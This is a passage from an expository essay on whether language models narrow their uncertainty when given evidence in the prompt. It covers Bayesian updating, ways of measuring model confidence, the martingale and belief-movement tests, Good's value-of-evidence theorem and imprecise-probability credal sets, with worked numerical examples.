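# Whether AI systems narrow their uncertainty when given relevant evidence in context

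## What a language model's uncertainty is and how it is read

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text in its prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, and repeats. People now put a lot of evidence into prompts, such as test results, documents, solved examples, and clues. Relevant evidence should usually make a model less uncertain. Probability theory determines how much the uncertainty should change, and experiments can check whether it changes by that much if there is a way to measure it.

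Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, ran a diagnostic system on the records of 546 emergency admissions and logged its probabilities after every test. One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen. Based on the history alone, the system gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, although surgeons had already removed the gallbladder, and 0.05 to the true cause, a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism). The probability of an embolism rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest. In patients with pancreatitis, blood test results for two pancreatic enzymes, lipase and amylase, raised the probability of the right diagnosis by 0.42 on average.

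The embolism patient is a striking example because Bao and colleagues picked cases in which the model was wrong at first and its confidence then shifted a lot. But average confidence across all admissions also rose, from 0.68 to 0.91. When they replaced the decisive results with normal ones, the share of diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.70 fell from about half to 4.2%, so the confidence did depend on the findings.

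Which evidence a model receives matters more than how much it receives. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) had GPT-5.5 diagnose 181 patients by requesting facts one at a time. After three requests, its diagnosis was right in 33.1% of cases. It was right in 63.0% when given the same number of facts that the model had chosen after seeing the complete file. The comparison somewhat favors the second condition, because a model that has seen the whole file can choose facts to fit a diagnosis it has already reached.

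### Bayes' rule and evidence in the prompt

The standard account of how evidence should change a probability is Bayes' rule. It takes a prior, the probability of a hypothesis d before the evidence e comes in, and turns it into a posterior, the probability afterwards:

P(d | e) = P(e | d) × P(d) / P(e)

Here P(e | d), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is easier to use with odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Raising the probability of an embolism from 0.45 to 0.96 raises the odds from about 0.8 to 24. This is justified only if the chest CT report is about 29 times as likely with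 an embolism as without one, which is plausible for a scan that can show the clot directly.

The same arithmetic can show that an update is too large. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, asked GPT-4 for the probability of a disease before and after a test, 100 times per case. In a case of suspected cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart), its median estimate rose from 3% to 69% after a positive result. The reference ranges were 1–4% before and 2–11% after. GPT-4's medians imply a likelihood ratio of about 72, while the reference values imply 2 or 3. GPT-4 was right to raise its estimate but raised it far too much. Clinicians did no better, with a median of 70% after a positive result. Yet on the one case that was purely a statistics problem, GPT-4 gave the correct answer of 2%, while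 the clinicians' median was 95%. The study is small and the model is old, but it shows that a model can solve a textbook Bayes'-rule problem and still update badly on a described patient.

A language model's design does not guarantee that it follows the rule. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. These weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so new information is only in the prompt. A few worked examples there can still change how the model handles the next item. Researchers call this in-context learning, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adapting to a task by conditioning alone. *MedClarify* (2026) warns that adding facts to a prompt does not guarantee consistent updating, because the model generates its confidence scores afresh at every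 turn and tends to focus on the same few salient details. The paper's diagnostic agent therefore does the Bayesian update in a separate step.

A coin of unknown bias gives the simplest case with an exact answer. Let θ be its chance of landing heads, and start with a uniform prior, on which every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After n tosses with k heads, the posterior is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The predicted chance of heads on the next toss is the average of θ under that posterior:

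∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ ÷ ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The result follows from the standard integral ∫₀¹ θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ dθ = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, after nearly all the factorials cancel. The predicted probability of heads is 1/2 before any tosses, 8/12 (0.67) after seven heads in ten tosses, and 0.70 after seventy in a hundred. The prior has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail. Anyone can put the same tosses in a prompt and compare the model's prediction with the formula.

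### Uncertainty that evidence can remove

Suppose instead that heads come up exactly half the time. The prediction is 1/2 before the first toss, 1/2 after ten and 1/2 after a hundred. What shrinks is the spread of the posterior over θ, whose standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.14 to 0.05. Ignorance about the bias is reducible uncertainty, also called epistemic, because more tosses can remove it. The outcome of the next toss of a coin known to be fair is irreducible, or aleatoric. A model that writes "50%" at every stage is right every time, and the number alone gives no clue whether the tosses had any effect on it. (Some theorists would represent the untested coin by a whole set of probabilities, a credal set, instead of a single 1/2.)

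*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses text tasks in which the irreducible part of the uncertainty is known exactly. For example, a simulated world generates a company, a fixed rule determines whether it defaults on its debts, and a memo reveals only some of the facts the rule uses. For one such memo, the true probability of default is 0.123, which is the best estimate anyone could give from that memo alone. A model that lacks the rule can still learn from example memos with known outcomes, and the main comparison provides 25 of these per test case. More examples improved the estimates of Jev, the model that Bao and colleagues mainly used, in two of the three simulated worlds and made little difference in the third.

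The 0.123 is irreducible only while the rest of the company's facts stay hidden. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty breaks down for language models that can ask questions or search. For example, the release date of the first Harry Potter film is uncertain until the user names a country, so whether that uncertainty is reducible depends on whether the conversation continues. They also find that the definitions in use contradict each other. If a learner has narrowed a coin's bias to two candidates, always heads or always tails, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to its minimum when defined as the number of candidates left. Methods that split one measured uncertainty into the two parts also do poorly in practice. In one comparison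 they cite, the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they were measuring nearly the same thing.

Kirchhof and colleagues grant that the terms still convey a rough intention and keep their use in training. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues defend the terms more strongly, but define them relative to the available experiments, so that uncertainty is reducible if one of those experiments could reduce it. Even uncertainty about a coin toss is then reducible for someone who can measure the coin's physical state. For evidence in a prompt, this relative definition seems the workable one, because specifying what could still be added to the prompt makes the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty clear again.

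### Scoring the numbers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

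Calibration alone is a weak test of whether a model uses evidence. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, studied 660 hospital patients, 43% of whom had sepsis. A forecaster who gave each patient a 43% chance of sepsis without opening a chart would be perfectly calibrated over the group, but would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Dai and colleagues find that the avoidable part of such a forecaster's error, measured by logarithmic loss, equals the mutual information between the evidence and the outcome, which is the information the forecaster ignored.

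### Where researchers read the uncertainty

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask how confident it is. Any chatbot can answer, but the number it gives is itself generated text and can be nearly constant. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, stated its highest confidence on 97.7% of questions while getting 57.2% of them right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. Evidence cannot raise confidence that is already at its maximum, so a model like this would look unresponsive whatever its prompt contained.

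Token probabilities avoid that problem, and on the same questions the entropy of Gemma's token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.701. They come directly from the model's computation, if the maker gives access to them. They work best when each answer is a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found large models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Without visible options, the probability splits among "Washington", "George Washington" and other wordings of the same answer, so a low figure may reflect only the choice of wording. Even a single-token format doesn't guarantee a useful number. Gao and colleagues read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from two older models, and the results always lay between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's chart contained.

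A researcher can also ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and count how many answers agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes several times as much computation as asking once. Bao and colleagues compared the agreement among five complete work-ups by a language-model agent with a single confidence question put to their own system. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.827 to 0.870, depending on the language model, and the single question had an AUROC of 0.831, with no clear difference between them.

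Wording also complicates measuring agreement, since two answers can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore measures how answers are spread across meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question and grouped two answers together if each entailed the other, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is H = −Σ p log p. H is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, and 0.61 with natural logarithms if seven name one drug target and three name another. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings.

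Semantic entropy depends on the probabilities of all the answers, so it can change while the confidence in one answer stays the same. If a model gives its leading diagnosis a probability of 0.5, the other half may belong to a single rival, which makes the entropy 1 bit (here with logarithms to base 2), or be spread evenly over five rivals, which makes it about 2.2 bits. A test result that ruled out four of the five and moved their probability to the fifth would cut the entropy by more than half but leave the confidence in the leading diagnosis at 0.5, so an experiment that recorded only that confidence would miss the effect.

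Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that a model makes the same way every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of only 0.58. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a consistently wrong model can have zero semantic entropy and still assign low probability to the tokens it wrote, which is a reason to record both measures.

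The remaining method, P(True), comes from Kadavath and colleagues. They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and read off the probability of the token "True". Showing it several of its other answers first helped. The weakness is that the same model both answers and judges, and models tend to find their own answers plausible. In the same study they trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. Its value rose when they added a relevant source text or a correct hint to the prompt, although its training had included neither. (Later probes ask whether the information in the prompt is sufficient to settle the question.)

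No method is best in every case. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of them on 50 hard science questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement tracked correctness best, with a rank correlation of 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence worked better than agreement for deciding which questions to skip. With so few questions, these differences could be noise. In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) got its best rankings by combining stated confidence with agreement.

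Combining the two readings helps, which suggests that each picks up something the other lacks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found the same in four models, where stated confidence and token probabilities each independently helped predict when a model would decline to answer. Signals decoded from inside the network carried more information than either. Similarly, a classifier that Gao and colleagues trained on their models' internal activations ranked the sepsis patients almost as well as a conventional classifier trained on the raw records. So when a model's stated confidence does not change after new evidence, the evidence may still have registered elsewhere in the model.

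## Why evidence reduces uncertainty on average but not every time

Evidence sometimes leaves even a perfect reasoner less certain than before, so an evaluation that penalizes every loss of confidence will penalize some correct answers. Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.1, and a test gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not the fault is there. The test is positive for 18% of machines, half of them faulty (0.1 × 0.9) and half of them sound (0.9 × 0.1). A positive result therefore raises the probability of a fault to 0.5. A negative result lowers it to 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012.

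If a fault counts as 1 and no fault as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a fault. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.

| | Chance of this result | Probability of a fault | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Squared change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.469 | |
| Positive result | 0.18 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.160 |
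| Negative result | 0.82 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.008 |
| Average after the test | | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.258 | 0.035 |

A positive result nearly triples the variance and more than doubles the entropy. Both still fall on average, because negative results, which lower both, are much more common. The increase is correct, because an engineer who was 90% sure that the machine was sound now has a good reason to doubt it. Her variance would fall after a positive result only if she put the probability of a fault above 0.9, which is far more than the test supports, or below 0.1, when a positive result should raise it. Similarly, the embolism patient's first scan in Bao and colleagues' study raised the probability of a clot from 0.05 to 0.45 and the variance from 0.05 to 0.25, and the second scan lowered the variance to 0.04.

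### Why the average cannot rise

The result for variance takes a few lines. Let Y be the unknown quantity, μ its mean before the evidence and m its mean afterwards. Write Y − μ as (Y − m) + (m − μ), square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because for each possible result Y is on average equal to m. What remains is the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | evidence)] + Var(m)

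The last term cannot be negative, so the average variance after the evidence cannot exceed the variance before it. The gap between them is the average squared distance that the evidence moves the mean.

For entropy, the expected reduction is the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the evidence. As Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show in their account of experiments, it has the form

H(Y) − E[H(Y | evidence)] = Σ p(y, e) log [p(y, e) / (p(y) p(e))]

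Substituting p(y)p(e)/p(y, e) for x in the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1 shows that the sum is never negative. It is zero only if Y and the evidence are independent. For the fault test, it is 0.21 bits.

How often evidence raises uncertainty depends on the kind of quantity being estimated. A yes-or-no belief becomes more uncertain whenever its probability moves closer to one half. The variance of a coin's bias can also rise. Starting from a uniform prior, three heads give a variance of 2/75, and three tails after that raise it to 2/72. A reader offered this example to correct the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had written in *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) that the variance could only fall. According to *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (Cook, 2026), if the prior is a beta distribution, the usual choice for coin biases, an outcome lowers the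 variance when the odds against it were no more than 2 to 1. After three heads, the odds against tails are 4 to 1. If the unknown is instead the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, and the prior is also normal, every observation lowers the variance by an amount that doesn't depend on how surprising the observation is.

### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

The average probability of a fault after the test is 0.1, the same as before it. Any evidence leaves this average unchanged, because the sum of P(e) × P(h | e) over all results e is P(h). This requirement on beliefs is called the martingale property, because a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. The engineer can therefore predict that she will probably become more certain, but not that her probability of a fault will go up.

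Such a prediction would be a mistake. If she puts the probability at 0.1 today and knows she will put it at 0.2 tomorrow whatever the test shows, the test has nothing to do with the change, and any good reasons for 0.2 are available to her today. She would also be open to a certain loss, because she would sell a bet that pays a dollar if there is a fault for 10 cents today and buy it back for 20 cents tomorrow. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of witch trials in which judges took running away as proof of guilt, and staying as a sign that the devil had detained the accused. Judges who counted both as evidence of guilt should have been more confident before they looked, or less confident afterwards.

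The martingale property concerns the average over everything that might be true, given what the reasoner knows. Among cases where the hypothesis is true, its probability should rise on average. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example in which the probability starts at 0.50 and rises to an average of 0.60 if the hypothesis is true, or falls to an average of 0.40 if it is false. In the fault test, the probability of a fault starts at 0.1 and moves to an average of 0.45 for faulty machines and 0.06 for sound ones. A researcher who tested only faulty machines would see a large, predictable rise and could mistake it for bias.

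### Movement and uncertainty reduction

The variance and squared-change columns of the table allow a second check. The expected squared change in the probability is 0.18 × 0.16 + 0.82 × 0.0077 = 0.035, and the expected fall in the variance is 0.090 − 0.055 = 0.035. For one step, this is the law of total variance again. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned it into a statistical test for beliefs that change many times. They add up the squared changes, call the total movement, and compare it with the fall in p(1 − p) from start to finish. If p is the belief before a step and p′ the belief after it, the difference between the two measures simplifies to

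(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

Under the martingale property, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero for any evidence and any number of steps. Checking this doesn't require knowing what the correct beliefs were. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain shows too much movement, and someone who becomes very certain with hardly any movement shows too little.

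When people receive a single piece of evidence, their beliefs move too much if they overreact to it or neglect the prior, and too little if they underreact or cling to the prior. A 2019 draft of the paper applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. On a large sports-betting market, prices moved about as much as uncertainty fell, after the economists removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

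A single history of updates rarely proves much. The embolism patient's two jumps add up to a movement of 0.42, while the variance fell by only 0.01. But a perfect reasoner who starts at 0.05 has an expected total movement of at most 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95), so the movement could still reach 0.42 or more in up to 11% of cases. Because the researchers picked that patient for the size of the shift, the numbers alone are no evidence of bad updating.

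The test also cannot detect any error when p is one half, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of beliefs that always move from 1/2 to 3/4, which violate the martingale property but pass the test. Checking the average direction of change would detect this violation. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) evaluates language-model agents with both the movement test and a check on predictable direction taken from *Martingale Score* (2025).

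### Which uncertainty should narrow

In the earlier coin example, seeing 32 heads in 64 tosses reduces the standard deviation of the bias from 0.289 to 0.061, but the entropy of the next toss stays at one bit. A model given these tosses should therefore narrow its range for the bias and remain just as uncertain about the next toss.

Most other results would also have narrowed the uncertainty about the next toss. After 60 heads in 64 tosses, the chance of another head is 61/66, or 0.92, and the entropy is 0.39 bits. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the entropy of a toss is 1 bit before any evidence and averages 0.72 bits once the bias is known, so earlier tosses can remove at most 0.28 bits on average. A researcher who wants confidence in the next toss to rise therefore needs to use a biased coin.

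### What makes evidence relevant

Evidence is usually called relevant to a hypothesis if it changes the hypothesis's probability, so both results of the fault test are relevant. But relevant evidence doesn't always reduce uncertainty. A result that moved the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would leave the variance and the entropy unchanged.

Relevance can also mean that an observation should reduce entropy on average across its possible results. The size of that reduction depends heavily on the prior. In *Inference* (2004), a chapter of MIT course notes, Paul Penfield works through a test for the Huntington's disease gene, with made-up error rates of 2% for false positives and 1% for false negatives. For someone with an affected parent, who starts with a 50% chance of having the gene, the test removes an average of 0.89 bits of the initial 1 bit of entropy. For someone with no family history,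 who starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance, it removes an average of 0.0006 bits. A positive result raises that person's probability only to about 0.5%, and their entropy rises from 0.0015 to 0.045 bits.

When people who build AI systems say that evidence reduces uncertainty, they usually mean that it makes a correct answer more likely. A reduction in entropy does not guarantee this, as the fault test shows. Without the test, the best guess is always "no fault", which is right 90% of the time. After a negative result, that guess is right 98.8% of the time. After a positive result, the two answers are equally likely, so any guess is right half the time. The average is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5, which is again 90%. The test therefore reduces expected entropy by 0.21 bits without making the best guess more accurate on average. It does improve the probability attached to the guess, since the expected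 Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.055, the same numbers as the variance.

In a particular case, the probability can also become less accurate. One sound machine in ten gives a positive result, which raises the engineer's probability of a fault from 0.1 to 0.5 and worsens the Brier score from 0.01 to 0.25. The engineer has still learned something true, the test result, and reasoned correctly from it. In *Decreasing accuracy through learning*, the philosopher Schwarz thinks that people who judge beliefs by their accuracy may have to accept that learning true things often makes beliefs less accurate. This is a problem for them only if they want every update to improve accuracy, because accuracy still improves on average over the possible results.

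Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the second sense, the expected reduction in entropy, to prompts. Let X be a question, Y the model's answer and C some extra context, such as a clarification, a document or a set of worked examples. The uncertainty that the context could remove is

I[Y | X; C] = H[P(Y | X)] − E[H[P(Y | X, C)]]

The first term is the entropy of the model's answers to the question alone. The second is the entropy with context added, averaged over the possible contexts. For a perfect reasoner, the difference between them is a mutual information and cannot be negative. For a language model, the difference can be negative, because the model computes its answers with and without context separately, and nothing in its design forces its probabilities without context to equal the average of its probabilities with context. Suppose a model gives the machine a 0.1 probability of a fault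 without a test result, 0.5 after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one. The formula then gives −0.43 bits. The model's average probability after the test is 0.34 rather than 0.1, so it also violates the martingale property.

A large positive value can also be misleading, because the formula uses only the model's own probabilities. If the model completely believes a false document, the entropy falls to zero and the document gets the highest possible score. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also suggest choosing, for each question, the context that reduces entropy the most. This makes sense for deciding what to ask, but if it were used to choose among existing results, it would keep a negative fault test and discard a positive one.

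### Why it pays to look anyway

If evidence can raise uncertainty and mislead, a reasoner might wonder whether to look at it at all. In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a version of this problem when he asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the answer that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good proved that making a free observation and then choosing an action has an expected utility at least as high as choosing straight away, and strictly higher unless the same actions are best whatever the result.

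In the proof, someone who sees the result before acting can pick the best action for each result, while someone who doesn't must pick one action for all of them. The first person can never do worse on average, because they can still choose the same action every time.

Suppose that an undetected fault costs $100 and a repair costs $20. Without the test, the engineer does better to leave the machine alone, at an expected cost of $10. After a negative result, leaving it alone is still better, at an expected cost of $1.22. After a positive result, leaving it alone would cost $50 on average, so she repairs it. Her expected cost with the test is 0.82 × $1.22 + 0.18 × $20 = $4.60, so the test is worth $5.40 to her. All of that value comes from the positive result, the one that makes her less certain. If a repair cost $60, she would leave the machine alone whatever the result, and the test would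 be worth nothing.

Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions. The observation must require no money, time or other resources, and making it must not affect the things that the decision depends on. The same actions must still be available afterwards. The reasoner must maximize expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, and know that she will do both. She also needs a single probability distribution, since the theorem can fail for sets of distributions (credal sets). Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without restrictions. For example, looking up the ending of a detective novel is free and informative, but it spoils the book. For language models, the condition about updating matters most, because a model that overreacts to a document violates it and may make worse decisions with the document than without it.

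Good also considered evidence that the reasoner already has. He treated this evidence as a record and counted consulting it as another observation, which is worth making if it takes almost no effort. Documents already in a prompt are a record of this kind.

### What a test can require of a model

When a task has a known Bayesian answer, a researcher can check the model's probability against that answer after each result, including results that should make the model less certain. Without a known answer, the researcher can check only averages. The model's average probability should be the same before and after the evidence, and movement should equal uncertainty reduction on average.

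These averages are a fair test only if the cases match what the model has been told. If half the machines in the experiment are faulty but the prompt gives a fault rate of 0.1, a perfect reasoner's probability will rise to 0.26 on average, and it will look biased even though every update was correct. It will also look biased if the researcher keeps only questions with a particular answer. When the prompt gives no fault rate, a predictable change can come from either a bad prior or bad updating, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

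If a model's stated probabilities vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, this adds about 0.005 to the measured movement at every step but doesn't change the average uncertainty reduction. In the fault example, this alone would make the movement look 14% too high. Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces the problem. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their test on data with a total movement below 3, so the fault test needs at least 86 machines.

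A researcher also has to decide in advance which quantity should narrow, and score the answers against what happened. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, show a model suited to straight-line data making wrong predictions about data from a curve, even though its predictions were narrower than the correct ones.

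## How a set of probabilities narrows, and when it cannot

In the earlier coin example, a probability of 0.5 for heads could rest on many tosses or on none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the evidence as equally balanced in the two cases, although the first has far more of it.

Many people act on this difference. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If people pick the bet they think more likely to win, the first choice implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single probability distribution fits both.

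Defenders of single probabilities can answer that the difference appears when new evidence comes in. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, a head on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.50 to 0.67. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises it only to 0.505. This answer works for learning, but it doesn't explain Ellsberg's bets or why the prior should be uniform.

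Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, illustrates the trouble with uniform priors using a puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 meters. If all side lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have sides of at most 1 meter. Those same cubes have faces of at most 1 square meter, but face areas range up to 4 square meters, so if all areas are equally likely, they make up only a quarter of the total. A person who knows nothing else about the factory has no neutral way to choose between a half and a quarter.

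### Updating a whole set

A credal set avoids this choice by including many probability distributions. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability any distribution in the set gives it, the upper probability is the largest, and the difference between them is the imprecision. (If the probabilities approach a smallest or largest value without reaching it, that limit is used.) The lower and upper probabilities of heads are both 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, so the imprecision is 0, but they can be 0 and 1 for a completely unknown coin, giving an imprecision of 1.

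The generalized Bayes rule updates the set by conditioning every distribution in it on the evidence E:

𝒫(A | E) = { p(A | E) : p in 𝒫 and p(E) > 0 }

In this version, distributions that gave the evidence zero probability drop out.

Suppose the engineer with the 90% accurate fault test doesn't know how common faults are, and so uses every prior from 0.05 to 0.20. A negative result narrows this interval to 0.006–0.027, but a positive result widens it to 0.32–0.69. This isn't dilation, in which every possible result widens the interval, because a negative result narrows it. After five positive results in total, if their errors are independent, the interval narrows to 0.9997–0.9999.

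If the engineer allows every prior from 0 to 1, no number of tests will narrow the range. Priors of 0 and 1 don't change, and every probability in between is the posterior of some prior in the set.

### An interval that narrows

The statistician Peter Walley found a credal set for the coin that starts at 0 to 1 and still learns. It consists of beta priors. A beta prior has the same effect as having already seen s tosses, of which a share t were heads, so s is the strength of the prior and t is its guess. After k heads in n real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

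(k + st)/(n + s)

The uniform prior has s = 2 and t = 1/2. Walley's imprecise beta model fixes s and includes every prior with t between 0 and 1. With s = 2, the interval for the probability of heads therefore runs from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2), and its width is 2/(n + 2).

| Tosses | Heads | Lower probability | Upper probability | Width | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
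| 8 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 32 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

In three of the four rows the uniform prior gives 0.50, while the interval shrinks from 1 to 0.03. The interval narrows as the reducible uncertainty about the bias falls. Its width depends only on the number of tosses, not on how they landed.

*Inferences from Multinomial Data* (Walley, 1996) extends the model to more than two outcomes. Walley wanted its conclusions not to depend on how someone divides the possibilities. His example is a bag of marbles of unknown colors. After one red marble in six draws, the interval for the probability of red with s = 2 is 0.125–0.375, however many colors the bag might hold. With a uniform prior, the probability of red would be 0.25 if the categories were "red" and "not red", but 0.12 if there were eleven colors.

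The data don't determine s, the number of observations that halves the initial imprecision. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard's (2006) tutorial on Walley's approach, suggests a value of 1 or 2. One reason for choosing at least 1 is that the intervals then cover the answers of several standard methods. For example, Bernard considers how plausible it is, after 8 successes in 10 trials, that the chance of success is at most one half. The significance tests and conventional priors he compares give values from 0.011 to 0.055, which are exactly the limits of the model's interval when s = 1. This shows that the choice agrees with standard statistical practice, but it is not evidence about any particular coin.

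So no single interval width is correct after 8 tosses, but a researcher can still check whether someone's intervals are consistent with each other. In this model, a width of 0.20 after 8 tosses implies s = 2, which requires a width of 0.03 after 64.

### Data that conflict with the prior

Someone who has handled similar coins might start with a narrower interval for the probability of heads, such as 0.60–0.80. How the interval then changes depends on whether the priors in the set also differ in strength. The table compares a set whose priors all have strength 10 with one whose priors have strengths from 2 to 10.

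| Data | Strength of 10 | Strengths from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60–0.80 | 0.60–0.80 |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.65–0.75 | 0.65–0.75 |
| No heads in 10 tosses | 0.30–0.40 | 0.10–0.40 |
| No heads in 100 tosses | 0.05–0.07 | 0.01–0.07 |

If every prior in the set has the same strength, ten tosses halve the width of the interval, even when all ten contradict the priors. If the strengths vary, ten tails widen the interval from 0.20 to 0.30, because the weak priors move much further than the strong ones. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) explains that surprising data can widen the interval only if both the guess and the strength vary. If the tails continue, the interval narrows again.

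*Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) treats the widening as a merit, because it makes conclusions more cautious when the data and the prior disagree. It also proposes a set that narrows by an extra amount when the two agree especially well. The caution makes sense for the coin because ten tails in a row are a reason to doubt that experience with the other coins applies to this one, and the range of strengths represents that doubt. An evaluation that required every relevant observation to narrow an interval would count this reasonable widening as an error.

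### Belief inertia

The narrowing stops altogether if the strength of the priors has no upper limit. Suppose the set contains every beta prior and a coin lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. One prior in the set has a guess of 0.95 and a strength of 8,000. Its probability of heads is now (7,600 + 500)/9,000, or 0.90. Even stronger priors give 0.99 or 0.999, and others give values just as close to 0. The interval is still (0, 1), as it would be after any finite number of tosses, which philosophers call belief inertia. Bernard likewise concludes that nothing is ever learned in the limit where s grows without bound.

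For each prior in this set, the probability of heads approaches the coin's true chance of heads as the tosses continue. But after any number of tosses, the set still contains priors so strong that their probabilities have hardly changed.

The set of all probability distributions is larger still, and includes some in which a head makes another head less likely. Bradley gives an example in which two tosses almost certainly differ. Let ε be a tiny number, and give "two heads" and "two tails" a probability of ε/2 each and the two mixed results (1 − ε)/2 each. The probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5 at first and falls to ε after a head on the first. Allowing only beta priors excludes such distributions, but as the 1,000 tosses show, that isn't enough to prevent inertia.

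### Whether respecting the evidence blocks learning

Inertia is a serious problem for people who use credal sets to avoid believing more than their evidence supports. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White stated a principle that seems to express this aim. Under this principle, only known chances justify a precise probability, and otherwise a person's probabilities should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. For a coin of unknown bias, every chance is open, so the interval has to be (0, 1).

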